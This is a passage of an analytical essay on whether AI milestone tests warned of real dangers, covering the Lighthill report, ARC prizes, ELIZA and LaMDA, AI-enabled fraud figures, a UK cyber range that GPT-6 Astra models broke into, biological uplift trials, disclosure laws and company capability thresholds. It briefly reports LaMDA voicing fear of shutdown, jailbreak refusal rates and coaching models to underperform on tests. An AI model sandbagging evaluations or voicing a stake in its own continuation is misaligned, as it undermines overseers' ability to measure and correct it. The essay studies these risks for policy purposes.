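Britain had a similar episode. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of the field had delivered the impact researchers had promised, and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment. His main technical argument was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then concentrated its support for AI in a few universities,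 and British AI research did not recover until the 1980s.

In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar found that Lighthill's report, often blamed for this decline, had more causes than the missed promises usually cited. The council had steered Lighthill's inquiry from the start. Lighthill had also long believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and he judged AI by that standard. He approved of work on automation and on explaining the brain, and objected mainly to the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. The missed forecasts were good evidence for his view, but he probably would have held it without them.

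In the United States, the Defense Department also cut support for open-ended AI research in the early 1970s. Researchers' unfulfilled promises may have contributed, but the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969, would have hurt AI research anyway because it required the department's research to have a direct military purpose.

Britain had cut AI funding out of disappointment, but later increased it out of fear that someone else might reach a milestone. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan for computers that would reason and converse, and the British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million in public and private money. The Fifth Generation project did not reach its most ambitious goals.

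### Prizes

Prizes offer the clearest evidence of how a test affects research, because entrants have to work on the test itself. The Loebner Prize offered little money and attracted mostly hobbyists and small teams, who found better ways to evade questions. Marvin Minsky disliked the contest and in 1995 offered $100 to anyone who persuaded Loebner to abandon it. Loebner responded by naming him a co-sponsor. Few researchers changed direction because of the prize, so it probably did little harm or good.

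The ARC prizes have had far more influence. In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams, who made 15,154 entries, and the number of research papers submitted nearly doubled to 90. Contestants had to publish their methods to collect a prize, which spread techniques such as retraining a model on each puzzle's examples. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all began to report ARC scores when they released models.

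The contest's effect on what entrants built is well documented, but its effect on the large companies' models is harder to establish. ARC Prize suspects that some developers trained on similar puzzles, which would mean that the test had led them to work on the test itself. However, scores first rose sharply with o1 and o3, which OpenAI had built to reason about mathematics, science and code as well. The company would have had strong commercial reasons to build them even without the ARC contests.

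## Whether the tests warned of danger, and their use in law and safety policy

Prizes and contracts reward people for meeting a test, but safety precautions require warning of harm before it happens. The record of whether the tests gave such warning is longest for conversation, because people worried about talking machines decades before any machine could pass for a person.

### Confiding in a program

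Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, and its effect on people disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped to build similar programs to act as therapists. Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of crediting a program with understanding.

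ELIZA was nowhere near passing the Turing test, but Weizenbaum's secretary confided in it knowing it was a program. Anyone waiting for a machine to pass the test would therefore have had no warning of this behavior, which worried Weizenbaum.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included checking the company's unreleased language model LaMDA for hateful language, told The Washington Post that the model was sentient. He published conversations in which it described a fear of being switched off. Google replied that the evidence did not support him and dismissed him in July. The conversations were not good evidence about LaMDA's inner life, because a program trained on human writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. The episode was, however, a useful early sign of how people would respond to such programs. Less than six months later OpenAI released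 ChatGPT, which made conversations of this kind available to the public.

Some of the gravest alleged harms involve people who were not deceived. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The New York Times reported that he knew he was talking to a program, and that the service displayed a reminder above the chat. The allegations do not establish the cause of his death, but the harm they describe is closer than fraud to the danger Weizenbaum had in mind.

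### Impersonation and fraud

In an essay in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared programs that pose as people to counterfeit money. He argued that both destroy a trust everyone relies on, so the law should punish those who make or pass on "counterfeit people" as it punishes counterfeiters. A year later, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 had passed a two-party test.

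The best official figures on the harm come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints of internet crime in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The bureau had not recorded such complaints separately in the previous two years.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
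| Fake business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| **All internet crime** | **$20,877 million** | **$893 million** | **4.3%** |

These are minimum figures, and they become less reliable as machines improve. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, so a program that imitated people perfectly would lead to no complaints mentioning AI. The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud, where it thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for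 AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so they probably allow for victims who never report a crime, but not for those who never notice the AI.

Software that imitates people caused harm before machines passed the Turing test. Turing had his players type so that their voices would not give them away, but criminals have since learned to copy voices. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were faked. People planned both frauds and used software for the disguise, so neither required a machine that could hold a conversation.

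Losses also did not jump when machines began to pass as human. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and have since risen by between 21% and 33% a year. Criminals already had people to talk to their targets. The FBI reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. A convincing chatbot mainly makes such conversations cheaper and lets one gang hold many more of them.

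The Turing test is also a poor measure of fraud risk because its score depends on the average judge, while a gang needs to fool only the most trusting people it contacts. If a gang contacts 10,000 people and one in a thousand believes its story, it has ten victims. The average loss in investment complaints mentioning AI was about $145,000. Judges chose ELIZA over a real person far more often than one time in a thousand. Machines could therefore be useful to criminals long before they could fool half of judges. The FBI's 2026 figures will allow the first year-on-year comparison of fraud involving AI.

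### Breaking into computer networks

None of the best-known milestone tests involves attacking a computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the results on its hardest range so far.

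Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Testers left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in.

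| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so this model's rate under these conditions is probably higher. The institute also reported that both Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this on its ranges before.

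Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions were easier than a real attack in several respects. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The range was also smaller than most company networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less ground to cover. The results are strong evidence that the models can find a route through a carefully built network, but they do not show whether a model could stay hidden from defenders. The institute regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities because a model that solves a range may be able to do more than the range can measure.

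Even this purpose-built test gave little warning. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months later. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

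The milestone tests provided even less warning. When the Astra models broke into Zero Energy, no robot had passed the coffee test, and the best public models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff. Anyone who expected danger only once machines could do ordinary jobs would have expected it later. Hacking probably came first for the same reason as mathematics, since an attacker learns at once whether a step has worked. Of the six main tests, the Nobel-discovery test comes closest to measuring the skills the institute described, but it measures them only through results that a prize committee would honour.

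### Biological misuse

The British government treats biological misuse of AI as a serious possibility. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (October 2026) states that increasingly capable AI systems create new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The new laboratory will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

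None of the milestone tests can measure the danger that AI will lower barriers to misuse, because they compare a machine with a person, often an outstanding one. Officials fear that a person with little training could do great harm without discovering anything new, by repeating work that experts already know how to do. The useful comparison is between novices with AI and novices without it, and researchers call the difference "uplift".

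Language models have outscored experts on questions about laboratory work, but a trial did not show that they help novices do it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed people with doctorates on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. On the institute's own question sets, the experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five basic tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Four people in the first group (about 5%) and five in the second (about 7%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit.

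Many readers attributed the result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. Newer models give more accurate advice, so the trial's reassurance in 2025 may already be out of date. The evidence is still mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported in October that the models the institute had tested still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish, while the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat.

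### Laws that assume machines can pass

Legislators regulated deceptive bots before a machine passed the Turing test. California's bot-disclosure law took effect in July 2019, five years before GPT-4's two-party result. It forbids anyone to use a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law applies equally to crude programs, the kind that worried legislators after the 2016 presidential election.

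A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. This comes close to writing the Turing test into law, with the reasonable person as judge. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The reminders address Weizenbaum's worry as well as Dennett's, although Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that she was talking to a program.

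The European Union's rule is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duty applies whatever a system's risk category, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Amendments passed in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

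A chatbot that discloses in its first message that it is an AI, as Article 50 generally requires, would fail a Turing test. The article makes an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the exception covers fewer systems as chatbots become harder to tell from people. Judges who had fifteen minutes with GPT-5 did no better than chance, so a company that relied on the exception for a fluent chatbot would be taking a risk to avoid adding one sentence.

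The rule does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, so it is a sensible precaution even without a reliable test. Its reach is limited because fraudsters will not comply. Dennett therefore wanted to make the companies that supply the technology responsible for marking its output, and Article 50 moves in that direction by requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer may still be able to avoid or remove the marks.

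### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

The EU first identifies the most capable models by the computation used to train them, rather than by testing what they can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Since August the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

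Computing power has two advantages over a milestone test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so precautions can begin early, and cannot lower it by coaching the model to do badly on a test. But it measures what went into a model, and better methods get more out of the same computing. Suppose that each year developers need only a quarter as much computing to reach a given ability. A model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could then be matched in 2026 with about 6 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

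The compute threshold also does not distinguish between kinds of danger. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which puts that model above the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5 below it, although judges took GPT-3.5 for human in half of their conversations. The threshold would therefore have missed a model that was already good enough at impersonating people to be a problem. It is more useful for deciding which models to test closely than for judging how dangerous they are.

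### When an AI can do a junior researcher's job

Companies' safety frameworks name the abilities that worry them and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra precautions. OpenAI's top threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", covers a model that can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, and the AI Security Institute's results support that judgement.

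Because of the rating, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and gave only approved security specialists access to the version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, which is one reason OpenAI also monitors accounts.

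Another kind of threshold takes the form of an employment test. Companies worry that AI able to do AI research could make its own development too fast for people to check, so they have tried to define the point at which AI does a researcher's job.

| Company and date | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself |
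| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The same two abilities as in 2024, now separate thresholds with separate precautions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
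| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams |

The first two versions of Anthropic's threshold concerned one junior employee, while the third concerned whole teams and the pace of their work. The March 2025 change mattered because the 2024 text had combined a junior researcher's job and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress in one threshold, though a company could reach the first well before the second. OpenAI shifted its focus from the tasks an AI can do to the help it gives people.

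Such changes were made partly because counting automated tasks gives a different result from counting automated jobs. If AI did 95% of a researcher's work almost instantly and the researcher did the rest, the researcher could get through about twenty times as much (1 ÷ 0.05), unless a shortage of computing power or the wait for experiments slowed the work. Yet the AI would not have fully automated a single job, so a threshold that requires full automation could remain unmet while research accelerated enormously. A threshold based on the pace of progress avoids this problem, but the company may see the change in pace only after it has happened.

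Companies have used benchmarks and their own staff to decide whether a model has reached the junior-researcher level. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic also surveyed 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, although their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity.

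A survey of this kind can mislead because its respondents work for the company that would face the consequences of a "yes", and because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. That trial used much older models, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but it shows that users can be wrong even about whether a tool helps. An outside evaluator who gave models and new recruits the same month of work would provide better evidence.

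Safety frameworks improve on the milestone tests by sometimes reversing the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a machine has passed the Turing test has to show it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic accepted the risk of acting too early, which makes sense when acting too late would be much worse.

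### Public warnings, false alarms and false comfort

Informal tests can warn the public because anyone can understand them. The best example is Google Duplex. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" like a person, and the people who answered did not seem to notice that they were talking to a machine. Critics objected that Duplex had deceived them, and within days Google promised that it would identify itself on calls. California's legislators were already considering their bot bill, so Duplex did not cause that law, but the demonstration probably changed Google's plans faster than a technical paper would have.

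The simplicity of these tests also spreads false alarms. When the University of Reading announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, one of the organisers, Kevin Warwick, called such a machine "a wake-up call to cybercrime". The danger was real, but a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old with poor English was not evidence that it had arrived. Acting on the announcement would have meant preparing for the wrong program, and people who saw through it had a reason to discount the next announcement.

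The more serious error is to treat a failed test as a sign of safety. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, often pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, a task a ten-year-old learns at once. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity's survival were nonsense, and that AI was not yet as clever as a cat. He was talking about machines taking control, not about people misusing them, and a break-in at a simulated company does not prove him wrong about that. But his dishwasher example is a version of the coffee test, and dangerous and harmless systems alike were almost certain to fail it. By the odds rule, that failure left the odds of danger unchanged.
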